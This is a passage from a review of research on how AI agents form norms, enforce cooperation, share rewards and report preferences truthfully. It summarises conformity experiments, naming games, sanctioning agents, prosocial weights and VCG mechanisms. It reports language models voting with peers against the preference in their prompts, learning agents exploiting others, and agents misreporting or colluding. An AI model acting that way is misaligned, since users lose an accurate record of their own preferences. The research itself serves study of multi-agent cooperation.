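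Four of the six models sided with their peers more often in the named ballot than in the secret one when there were four peers. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models tested, did not respond to any of the social conditions. The other five also conformed more when the prompt said that their peers had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, an example of informational influence.

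Irrelevant cues also affected some models. Four models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had endorsed in past meetings, and three were more likely to follow a stranger in the same colour shirt as that speaker. All these results come from short invented scenarios that differed by one or two sentences, so they may be weak evidence about agents with real tasks and long histories. They do suggest that visibility alone can move a model towards its peers, which a norm could use to support cooperation. But each model that conformed also voted against the preference in its prompt, so a public vote among such agents is a poor record of what they or their users prefer.

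### How conventions form among language models

A group needs to settle on a standard before its members can follow it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how this happens using a naming game. They repeatedly paired agents at random within populations of 24, all running on the same model. Both agents in a pair chose one of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if their choices matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but the prompt did not mention the population or offer a reward for wider agreement.

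Every population settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds, where one round means as many interactions as there are agents. Agreement also emerged in populations of 200 and with 26 letters to choose from. The agents mostly repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure.

The populations also favoured particular letters, even when individual agents did not. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3 percent of the time, because the model reacted asymmetrically to its history. After one sequence of two failures it chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Each agent's slight preference for M made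 M more common in its partners' memories, and most populations settled on M. A developer who tested a single agent before its first interaction would not have found this bias.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents discovered anything. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. The models may therefore have been reproducing published research from their training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that training data may shape results, but maintains that group dynamics can still be genuine and differ between models. Prior knowledge of the game would explain why agents converge on one letter, but not which letter they choose. For someone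 who only wants agents to coordinate, where the skill came from matters less than whether it carries over to situations outside the training data.

Convergence is also less certain outside small populations where any agent can meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical run had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had reached a single one. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 agents, using choice probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models. Agreement took up to 12 times as long when each agent could interact with only four neighbours as when it could interact with anyone.

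A minority that never changes its choice can overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the minority had to make up from 2 to 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and on which convention was in place. The required share also depends on the minority's position in the network. In the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median required share was 3 percent if the minority held the best-connected positions and 35 percent if it held the least connected ones.

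All these experiments involve pure coordination. Once everyone else says M, an agent gains nothing by saying Q. The scheduling agents might use the same process to agree on a file format or on when "night" begins. But each agent loses one unit by waiting until night, however many others wait, so a norm of waiting needs further support.

### Penalties and who pays for them

A scheduling agent gains 1 by running its jobs in the daytime, so its peers' penalties must total more than 1 to deter it. Suppose eleven groups share the cluster, and each of the other ten agents refuses the offender a favour worth 0.15 for each daytime job. The offender gains 1 and loses 1.5, so waiting is the better choice. If peers notice only half of all daytime jobs, the expected loss falls to 0.75, which is too small to deter the agent.

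Refusing favours may also harm the agent that refuses. Suppose each refusal loses that agent 0.05 in goodwill. If one of the ten stops punishing, it saves 0.05, and the remaining penalties still total 1.35, which is enough to deter defection. Every other agent has the same reason to stop. Once four have stopped, the penalties total only 0.9 and an agent again gains by defecting. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, subject to the same free-riding it is supposed to prevent.

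Boyd and Richerson offered a solution in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They considered agents that punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish. In the cluster, an agent that declined to punish would save 0.05 but lose 1.35 when the other nine refused it favours, so it does better to join in. If everyone complies, nobody has to punish, so the norm takes little effort to maintain.

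The "anything else" in their title follows from the same arithmetic, which never used the benefit of 2 that waiting brings to others. If the norm instead required every agent to spend one unit a day on a status report that nobody reads, the same penalties would keep agents writing the reports. They could even sustain a norm of running large jobs at noon, which would hurt everyone. Punishment can make almost any behaviour stable once enough agents enforce it, so a norm's stability is not evidence that it does any good.

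The argument also assumes that enforcers are already common. A lone enforcer in the cluster would impose a penalty of 0.15 on each defector, deter none of them and reduce its own payoff with every attempt. A group needs some other way to start enforcement, and several researchers have studied whether learning can provide it.

### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn by trial and error what their group punishes. All agents can see a record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, which predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent then receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that its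 classifier predicts the group would disapprove of, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

In one of the two test games, sixteen agents eat and replant berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone benefits if the group plants only one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, while nobody favours blue. The agents therefore have to agree on a colour and share the planting, which takes time away from eating. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can spot a free-rider. Agents punish by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it for another 25. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents concentrate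 on cleaning one kind.

In both games, groups of these agents coordinated better and earned more total reward than ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. They used the punishment beam about as often as ordinary agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from whom they punished. Chance patterns in early behaviour grew into norms because each agent that joined in made the pattern clearer to the rest, which is how the group overcame the problem of getting started.

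The same process led some groups to settle on blue. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the group stayed with it even though every member preferred another colour. Boyd and Richerson's result allows for this kind of outcome.

The results depended on some of the design choices. In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the full public record. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after a certain point. Otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined, possibly because the classifiers no longer identified a behaviour as wrong once it had disappeared. Vinitsky and colleagues used the bonus to give each agent a motive to punish with the group, so their experiments do not show that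 self-interested agents would punish at a loss to themselves. On an open platform, a developer could leave out the bonus and leave enforcement to other people's agents.

### Why arbitrary rules can help

Norms often include rules with no apparent purpose, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) found that such rules can help agents learn to enforce the rules that matter.

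The agents foraged for 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry. The delay made it very hard to work out which berry was poisonous. Some groups had no rules. In others, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. A third set of groups had this taboo and a second one, on a harmless berry. An agent could punish another by firing a beam, which took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

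Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. Groups with a taboo on those berries learned first to punish offenders and then to avoid the berries. Adding a "silly rule" that also forbade a harmless berry gave agents more offenders to practise punishing early in training. Later, these groups ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one taboo, although twice as many types were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. They also kept punishing accurately, while some groups with one taboo went back to punishing innocent agents.

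The silly rule also had drawbacks. Each justified punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, and half the rules protected nobody. The groups with two taboos earned more overall only in the middle of training. Their advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not in every setting. Köster and colleagues also supplied the rules, and the game marked offenders without error. Most importantly, the game rewarded agents for punishing correctly. This keeps the burden of enforcement off the enforcers, but somebody has to run a system that takes points from offenders and gives them to enforcers. In this respect the experiment is closer to a contract than to an unwritten norm.

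### Enforcement among LLM agents

Language models don't have to learn to enforce norms from scratch, because their training data includes a great deal about human norms. Muralidharan and colleagues tested how useful this is in a repeated public goods game. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could contribute up to 10 units and got back 0.4 units for each unit it contributed. All the agents in a run used the same small model, which was GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B.

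The researchers argue that cooperative behaviour alone does not prove that a norm exists, since agents might be imitating one another or contributing for strategic reasons. A norm also requires shared expectations about what others do and about what one ought to do. They therefore asked each agent privately about both kinds of expectation after every round, and showed the agent its own answers before its next decision. Asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 units in all four models. The agents came to agree closely on what others typically gave, but less closely on what they ought to give.

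Agents penalized one another by scoring their groupmates after each round, and low scores reduced an agent's chances of joining groups later. Agents gave up nothing by rating others, so none had a reason to leave the rating to the rest. Those that gave less than their groupmates did receive lower ratings, but they hardly raised their contributions in response. Discussion before each round was linked to a further increase in these agents' contributions, nearly six times as large as their response to ratings, although it did not reliably raise the overall level of contributions. The prompt had told agents that they could adjust to what others contributed and to what the group seemed to expect, so they did not come up with the idea of following a norm on their own.

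Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers observe agents outside the laboratory. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts, which they assumed all belonged to AI agents, to see whether agents correct one another when someone shares risky instructions. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", and a comment as enforcement if it contained warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". By this measure, 18.4 percent of posts contained instructions. Those posts drew a larger share of warnings and slightly less endorsement than other posts. Insults were rare throughout, and most comments neither endorsed nor warned.

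This is weak evidence of a norm. Dangerous commands and harmless advice can contain the same keywords, and an instruction gives readers more to warn about than a musing does. Manik and Wang could not see whether any agent followed an instruction, or whether a warning stopped an agent from doing so. An agent trained by its developer to flag risky commands would post such warnings whatever its peers did. Evidence that agents had learned from one another to warn, or that offenders changed their behaviour after being warned, would be more convincing.

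### Norms without reported preferences

An agent can follow a norm without being told its peers' preferences, as long as it can see what they do and what they punish. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this a major practical advantage, because a company may regard its agents' goals as a trade secret, or may have built those goals from users' private data. Human drivers can't publish their preferences from moment to moment either, but they can honk to show disapproval. If nobody asks agents for their preferences, an agent also can't bend a norm in its favour by exaggerating how much it wants something. However, the norm still depends on accurate records of conduct, which a dishonest agent could corrupt with false reports about a rival.

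However, a norm takes no account of preferences that nobody reports. The groups that settled on blue berries had no procedure for discovering that every member preferred another colour. A norm may also be too rigid for unusual cases, such as the urgent job whose delay would mean a loss of 3 for its group. If the penalties totalled 1.5, the agent would still run the job at once, as it should, but if they totalled 4, it would wait. Its peers could agree to excuse urgent jobs, but they would then have to ask which jobs are urgent, and agents would again have a reason to exaggerate.

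## The case for rewarding agents for others' welfare

A strict norm of waiting can make an agent hold back an urgent job even when the delay would reduce its own group's payoff by 3 and spare the other group a loss of only 2. An agent that gave enough weight to both groups' payoffs would wait on ordinary days but run the urgent job, without needing a rule about urgency.

Developers can give others' welfare some weight in an agent's goals, but they and the agent's users then have to accept that it will sometimes put others first. Alternatively, agents can remain self-interested and reward one another for help. This works only if they notice the help and have a reason to reward it.

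### A built-in weight

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that agents need such a weight however good the rules are. They describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises

V = *u* + λ*W*

Here *u* is the agent's own payoff, *W* is the sum of all agents' payoffs (including its own), and λ is the prosocial weight. An agent with λ = 0 is purely self-interested.

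If a scheduling agent waits, its own payoff falls by 1 and the other group's rises by 2, so *W* rises by 1. *V* therefore changes by λ − 1, and the agent waits if λ is above 1, whatever the other agent does. When λ is 2, the agent on the left ranks the outcomes as follows.

| | Other agent waits | Other agent runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 10 | 6 |
| **Agent runs at once** | 9 | 5 |

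Because *W* already includes the agent's own payoff, the agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 + λ and the other group's a weight of λ. At a λ of 1, it values the other group's payoff half as much as its own, rather than equally. However large λ becomes, the agent never values another's payoff more than its own.

An agent with any λ runs the urgent job at once, because waiting would lower the agent's own payoff by 3 and the total by 1.

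In the stag hunt, a prosocial weight lets agents cooperate with less trust in each other. With Skyrms's payoffs, a λ of 1 lowers how sure a hunter must be that the other will hunt stag from 75 percent to 50 percent, and this threshold approaches 37.5 percent as λ grows. It never reaches zero, because hunting stag alone lowers the total payoff as well as the hunter's own, so two prosocial hunters who each expect the other to hunt hare will still both hunt hare.

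Huang and colleagues also proved that the weight cannot undermine an efficient equilibrium. If the outcome with the highest total payoff is already an equilibrium among self-interested agents, no agent can raise its own payoff by deviating, and no deviation can raise the total. The outcome therefore remains an equilibrium when everyone has the same λ. But the weight may create new, worse equilibria. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues found in 2010 that altruism can do harm in some congestion games, where travellers choose among routes that slow down as more people use them. Huang and colleagues reply that these games are not social dilemmas, since no route is always the cooperative choice. The finding therefore doesn't contradict their theorem, but AI agents will presumably face congestion too.

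### What an enforcer cannot tell apart

The argument that good rules are not enough comes from the economics of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart helped to develop. Suppose that on some days the other group has no work for the cluster. On those days, running a large job in the daytime gains the agent's group 1 and harms nobody. The two groups together do best if the agent waits when the other group has work and runs its job at once when it doesn't. The enforcer can see when the job ran, but not whether the other group had work.

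A payment above 1 makes a self-interested agent wait every day, and a payment below 1 makes it run its job at once every day. If half the days are idle, either contract loses an average of half a unit a day compared with the best plan. An agent with a λ above 1 makes the right choice every day, as long as it knows whether the day is idle.

Huang and colleagues generalise this example. A state is a full description of the circumstances that affect payoffs. States that the enforcer cannot tell apart form a cell, and a mechanism must apply the same rule throughout a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states, as with the busy and idle days.

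They then define a mechanism's cooperation gap as the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents could reach. Their main theorem is that every admissible mechanism leaves a gap under a condition called strict incontractibility. The gap is at least the probability of the least likely state times the smallest loss from any wrong combination of actions. Agents with a high enough λ can close it if they can observe what the best outcome is.

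### How much the theorem assumes

Strict incontractibility means that under every admissible mechanism, there is a positive probability of reaching a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. Self-interested agents must fall short of the highest total in those states and can at most match it in all others, so they also fall short on average. The proof is correct, and it is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

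How much such states matter in practice depends on how often they occur and how much is lost when they do. Suppose the other group is idle on only one day in a hundred. Averaged over all days, a contract that makes the agent wait every day loses 0.01 units a day by waiting when the group is idle and gains 0.99 by waiting when it isn't. That loss is too small to justify building a different kind of agent.

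Huang and colleagues describe two situations that guarantee a gap in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first, an agent can defect without changing the evidence. For example, if the cluster keeps no record of when jobs run, the agent pays the same whether it waits or not, so payments cannot deter it from defecting. In the second, the enforcer can see the defection but cannot charge enough to deter it, as when a platform limits payments to 0.8 and an agent gains 1 by defecting. A platform operator can check for both problems and may be able to fix them with better records or higher limits.

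The researchers accept that their theorem does not apply if a contract can cover every relevant circumstance, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They consider complete contracts unrealistic. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole gave a well-known reason to doubt this in 1999. They argued that parties who can foresee the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate need not describe future circumstances, because they can write the contract in terms of payoffs instead. Other economists have replied that real parties have limited foresight and often renegotiate.

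On the cluster, such a contract might require asking the other group each day whether it has work. If the group is paid for saying yes, it has a reason to exaggerate its needs. A prosocial agent that has to ask the same question is equally vulnerable to exaggeration. Prosocial agents have the greatest advantage over contracts when they can see something that an enforcer cannot.

### Tests with hidden effort

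Huang and colleagues tested five language models in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts framed as business decisions about AI safety. In half the games, each action had a high-effort and a low-effort version, and a contract could specify the action but not the effort. On the cluster, two agents might both wait until night, and each could also make an effort to pack its jobs tightly to leave room for the other. The following table applies the paper's formula for hidden effort to the scheduling agents' payoffs when both wait.

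| | Other makes an effort | Other makes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent makes an effort** | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2 |
| **Agent makes no effort** | 2, 1.58 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If the other agent makes an effort, a self-interested agent does better without one. A contract that enforces waiting cannot prevent this.

The researchers told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction. Models played once, with either no contract, a negotiated contract that nobody enforced, or a negotiated contract that software enforced. The scores below are the percentage of hidden-effort games in which both players chose the combination with the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models.

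| Game and contract | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

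Even with enforced contracts, selfish models did worse than prosocial ones, by 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. When the researchers removed hidden effort, the gap fell to 16 points in both games and was not statistically significant. This supports their claim that contracts and prosocial goals can substitute for each other when a contract covers everything that matters, and complement each other when it does not.

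The scores exaggerate the loss, however, because they count every outcome except the best as a complete failure. In the cluster version, the total is 3.67 if both agents make an effort and 3.58 if only one does, yet the second outcome would score no better than mutual defection. Measured by payoff, selfish models with enforced contracts did 63 percent as well as prosocial models without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 percent as well in the stag hunt. Hidden effort did not cause all of this loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish models' contracts produced the cooperative action only 82 percent of the time, although a contract could have required it.

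The prosocial models achieved near-perfect scores, but they had instructions to maximise the total payoff and a table from which to calculate it. Their success shows that a prosocial goal is effective once an agent has it and knows everyone's payoffs, but provides little evidence about whether developers can instil such a goal reliably.

The results for models given no instruction complicate the argument most. Without a contract, these models rarely reached the best outcome, but an unenforced contract raised their scores to about 90 percent. GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 93 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. A purely self-interested agent would ignore an unenforced agreement, so these models were giving weight to something other than their own payoff. One possible reason is the prompt, which in an example printed in the paper reminds the model of the agreement and tells it to honour its commitment.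 Ordinary models may therefore need much less added prosociality than the comparison with selfish models suggests, at least after they have made a promise.

This also makes it hard to treat λ as a fixed property of a model. Huang and colleagues estimated it from games without contracts, hidden effort or instructions, using a statistical model in which agents choose actions with higher payoffs more often but sometimes make mistakes. They estimated λ to be at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, far above the threshold of 1 for the scheduling agents, and between 0 and 0.11 for the other four models. The researchers conclude that most current models need deliberate intervention to become prosocial. But an agent with a fixed λ near zero would not have responded to an unenforced contract as GPT-5.4 did.

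### Tests in a shared fishery

Huang and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a natural resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. The remaining stock doubles each month, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely from a full lake, which comes to 600 tons over the 12-month game. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. In a second version, the stock grows by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random each month. The researchers varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five.

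Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake productive about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tons in the steady version and made no clear difference in the random one.

Enforced contracts failed mainly because the agents drafted them badly. One group of GPT-4o agents limited each member to 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons, although a full lake can sustain 10 tons each. Agents also left emergency limits in place too long, and they renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was demonstrably inefficient. In the steady version, the agents could have written a contract that achieved the best result, so these losses don't reflect a limit on what contracts can do. *CoopEval*, where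 contracts did well, used much simpler games.

If incomplete contracts were the main reason the prosocial agents did better, their advantage should have been larger in the random version, where nobody could know the month's growth in advance. Their advantage there was 109 tons, slightly less than the average across both versions. The fishery results are therefore stronger evidence that current models govern a shared resource poorly when they act selfishly than that the theorem explains why.

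### Exploitation and partial contracts

On the cluster, a prosocial agent gets 0 when it meets a selfish one, while a selfish agent in its place would get 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a shared resource collapse, and that a lone exploiter gains more than anyone else. They propose that agents prove they are prosocial before others deal with them, for instance by letting others inspect their code. Without such proof, users have a reason to switch to selfish agents, and the prosocial ones may disappear.

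Users may also object to the way the formula adds up payoffs. An agent with a λ of 6 would give up 5 units of its own group's payoff so that another group could gain 6. Huang and colleagues note that maximising a total can produce unfair results. Their experiments avoid the problem because the outcome with the highest total is also fair and good for each agent.

A contract can reduce both problems. Suppose a lone defector on the cluster has to pay the other agent *t*. The payment does not affect the total, so waiting now changes V by *t* − 1 + λ, and an agent waits if λ is above 1 − *t*. A payment of 0.5 is too small to make a self-interested agent wait, but it is enough for an agent with a λ of 0.6. It also leaves a prosocial agent with 0.5 instead of 0 if the other agent defects. So when an enforcer cannot charge the full amount, a smaller payment can still be enough if the agents have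 a modest prosocial weight.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* agrees with the advocates of contracts that good mechanisms are necessary. Zhijing Jin co-wrote both this paper and *CoopEval*.

### Rewards from peers

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object to relying on a built-in weight on others' welfare, arguing that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt one. They look for solutions that use only the rewards already in the game. If agents can pay each other, an agent may help others because it benefits from doing so.

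In 2020, Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced the simplest version, gifting, which lets agents give away some of their own reward when they act. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) that self-interested agents give nothing in any equilibrium of a game played once, because a gift only lowers the giver's payoff. Mutual defection therefore remains the only equilibrium between the scheduling agents, even when they can give gifts.

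When a game has several equilibria, gifts can still affect which one learning agents reach. In Wang and colleagues' stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version of the game. With a loss of 6, hunting is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than 87.5 percent likely to hunt, so learning agents often settle for foraging. Agents that could make gifts during training learned to hunt together more often. Wang and colleagues explain that early gifts make hunting alone less risky. But recipients get these gifts whatever they do, so the gifts cannot make hunting a better choice than foraging. The benefit comes from how the agents learn, and agents stop giving once they have settled on an equilibrium.

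*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gave agents a reason to reward others. Ordinary trial and error does not teach an agent to reward others well, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. The paper's method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), accounts for this delay.

Each LIO agent has one component that chooses its actions and another that decides how much to reward each of the other agents for theirs. After the agents play a game, each recipient adjusts its behaviour in response to all the reward it got, including reward from peers, and the agents play again. Each giver then checks how this change in behaviour affected its own reward from the game, subtracts the reward it gave away, and adjusts how much it gives to improve the result.

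One test was the two-player Escape Room, where one agent can leave through a door and get 10, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1. The best possible total is 9. Agents trained in the ordinary way ended with negative totals, because neither would pull the lever without being rewarded for it. LIO agents came close to 9, and the agent that left through the door rewarded the one that pulled the lever. In Cleanup, the game with the orchard and the polluted river, one LIO agent learned to clean the river, and the other learned to eat apples and reward the cleaner.

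To adjust the rewards it gives, a giver has to calculate how a slightly larger reward would change what the recipient learns. In the main version, it uses the recipient's internal parameters and how learning changes them. Agents from competing developers are unlikely to share these. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' parameters from their behaviour. Agents in this version solved the Escape Room more slowly and still needed access to the others' observations and rewards.

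LIO also lets an agent influence others for its own benefit. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected. Their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Recipients cannot refuse a reward, and the researchers leave preventing such misuse to future work.

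The method depends on the recipients still learning. A payment could also motivate a language model that has finished training, if its user has told it to earn money. But the payer would then have to offer the payment in advance and give the model some reason to believe the offer, which would again require a contract or a reputation.

### Sharing future rewards

Willis and colleagues propose a single agreement, made before the game starts, in which each agent commits to give the others a fixed share of whatever it earns. Each agent therefore profits from the others' success. They then calculate the game's self-interest level, which is the largest share of their earnings that agents can keep while cooperation remains each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

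Suppose each of the two scheduling agents keeps a share *s* of its payoff and gives the rest to the other. When an agent waits, its own payoff falls by 1 and the other's rises by 2, so after sharing it loses *s* and gains 2(1 − *s*). Waiting is better if 2(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, which means *s* must be less than two thirds. If each agent keeps 60 percent, an agent that waits gets 2 instead of 1.8 when the other waits, and 1.2 instead of 1 when the other does not.

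At the two-thirds limit, an agent receives half as much from each unit the other agent earns as from each unit it earns itself. A λ of 1 produces the same ratio, although agents at the two-thirds limit give no weight to anyone else's welfare.

Willis and colleagues found that group size matters much more in some games than in others, and that in some large groups agents would have to give away almost everything. In the public goods game, for example, if each contribution grows by half before everyone shares it equally, three players can each keep at most half of their reward, and ten can each keep at most 15 percent. The required built-in weight, λ, rises only from 1 with three players to 1.7 with ten, and never exceeds 2. This is because an agent can give away each unit of reward only once but can give weight to any number of others at the same time.

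Reward sharing does not need to mention actions or circumstances, which is an important advantage over the contracts that Huang and colleagues criticise. On the cluster, an agent that keeps 60 percent of its payoff will wait on busy days, when it would otherwise share in the other group's loss. On idle days there is no loss to share, so it will run its job at once. The enforcer does not need to know which days are idle, but it must measure each group's payoff, including anything hidden that reduces it, such as effort. If a payoff is private, its owner can keep more of it by reporting less.

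### Help that nobody sees

Even when agents share a common reward, they may not learn what helps others. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies this with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors are open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it so the second can pick it up. The first agent loses nothing by leaving the key, but an agent that finds it cannot tell whether the other agent left it there.

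Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, including several designed for cooperation. All of them opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Several learned to almost never drop the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key did not solve the problem. When the agents could also see their own last action, one of the simplest algorithms began to succeed, though its results varied widely between runs. The researchers then added a correction to its learning rule that made it succeed more reliably.

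Neither agent could gain by keeping the key, so this was not a social dilemma. The agents failed because they could not connect the large reward with the earlier act that made it possible. A language model might avoid this problem by reading the rules and working out that it should leave the key. Peer reward is also limited because agents cannot reward help they do not notice. Agents that learn from such rewards may neglect hidden help and put their effort into whatever wins their peers' approval.

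## Whether a group can be given reason to report truthfully

Prosocial weights, shared rewards and payments set equal to the harm done all require knowing how much each participant gains or loses, which often only the participant knows. Suppose a helper has 12 hours to divide between two agents, A and B, and wants to maximize their total benefit. Each agent's benefit is the strength of its need times the square root of the hours it gets. The true strength is 1 for both agents, but the helper has to ask them for it. To maximize total reported benefit, the helper divides the hours in proportion to the squares of the reported strengths, so if A reports 2 and B reports 1, A gets four times as many hours as B.

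| Reports | Hours for A and B | A's true benefit | B's true benefit | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 6 and 6 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| A doubles its report | 9.6 and 2.4 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.65 |
| Both double their reports | 6 and 6 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 |

A gains 0.65 by exaggerating and B loses 0.90. B has the same incentive, and if both exaggerate, they return to the even split, but the helper can no longer tell from the reports how much each agent needs the hours. Suppose A's need really doubles one week. Honest reports would give A 9.6 hours and produce a total of 7.75. If 2 is the highest number the helper accepts and both agents always report it, the helper still divides the hours evenly, and the total is only 7.35.

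### Charging agents for the loss they cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, charges each agent for the loss it causes the others. If A were absent, B would get all 12 hours and a benefit of 3.464. When both are honest, B gets only 2.449, so A pays the difference of 1.015 from its own benefit of 2.449 and keeps 1.43. If A doubles its report, B's benefit falls to 1.549, and A pays 1.915 out of 3.098 and keeps 1.18. Halving its report would also leave A with 1.18, so A does better by being honest than by either misreport.

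The method works for any number of agents and any set of outcomes. If the helper chooses outcome *x*, agent *i* ends up with

*v*ᵢ(*x*) + (the others' reported benefit from *x*) − (the others' reported benefit if *i* were absent)

where *v*ᵢ is the agent's true benefit. The agent's report cannot change the last term. The agent therefore wants the helper to maximise its true benefit plus the others' reported benefit, and a truthful report makes the helper do exactly that. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

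These payments keep the agents honest only if the money leaves the group. A and B together pay 2.03 of their 4.90, so they would have done better if the helper had divided the hours evenly without asking. But if each agent received the other's payment, A could raise its net benefit from 2.449 to 2.460 by understating its need by a tenth, since that increases what B has to pay. The gain is tiny here, but when agents may have any preferences, no system of payments can make honesty a dominant strategy while always selecting the best outcome and always summing to zero. A related scheme charges each agent the loss its report would cause on average, given everyone's beliefs about likely needs. Those payments can go back to the group, but honesty is then best only if the others are honest too and the beliefs are correct.

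Agents can also collude. If A and B both report a tenth of their true need, they still get 6 hours each, but each pays only 0.10 and keeps 2.35. Either could then gain by breaking the pact, because it would keep 3.13 if it reported honestly while the other still understated its need. The pact is itself a prisoner's dilemma, which should reassure the helper unless the agents can bind themselves with the kind of contract described earlier.

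Finally, the agents must be able to pay, and a unit of payment must be worth the same to each of them. Under this assumption, known as quasi-linear utility, an agent's payoff is the value of the chosen option to it plus any money it receives (Babaioff and Feige, 2019, *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*). The mechanism measures willingness to pay, so where users differ greatly in wealth, a rich user's mild preference can outweigh a poor user's urgent need.

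*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that VCG assumes each agent has one fixed set of values, while a language model may rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts. The paper claims that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting strictly worse than another report. This matters most for agents that have no values apart from their prompts. If an agent reports for a user with stable preferences, its sensitivity to wording produces mistakes, but the payments still make accurate reporting best for the user.

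### What no procedure can achieve

A more complex procedure, such as several rounds of bidding or bargaining, can do little to avoid these drawbacks. The revelation principle, which Roger Myerson and other economists developed in the 1970s, explains why. For any equilibrium of any procedure, the designer can build a second procedure in which participants report their preferences and the procedure carries out the strategies they would have used in that equilibrium. Lying would only make it carry out a strategy that the participant could have chosen in the original procedure and had no reason to choose. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the second procedure, and it leads to the same outcomes.

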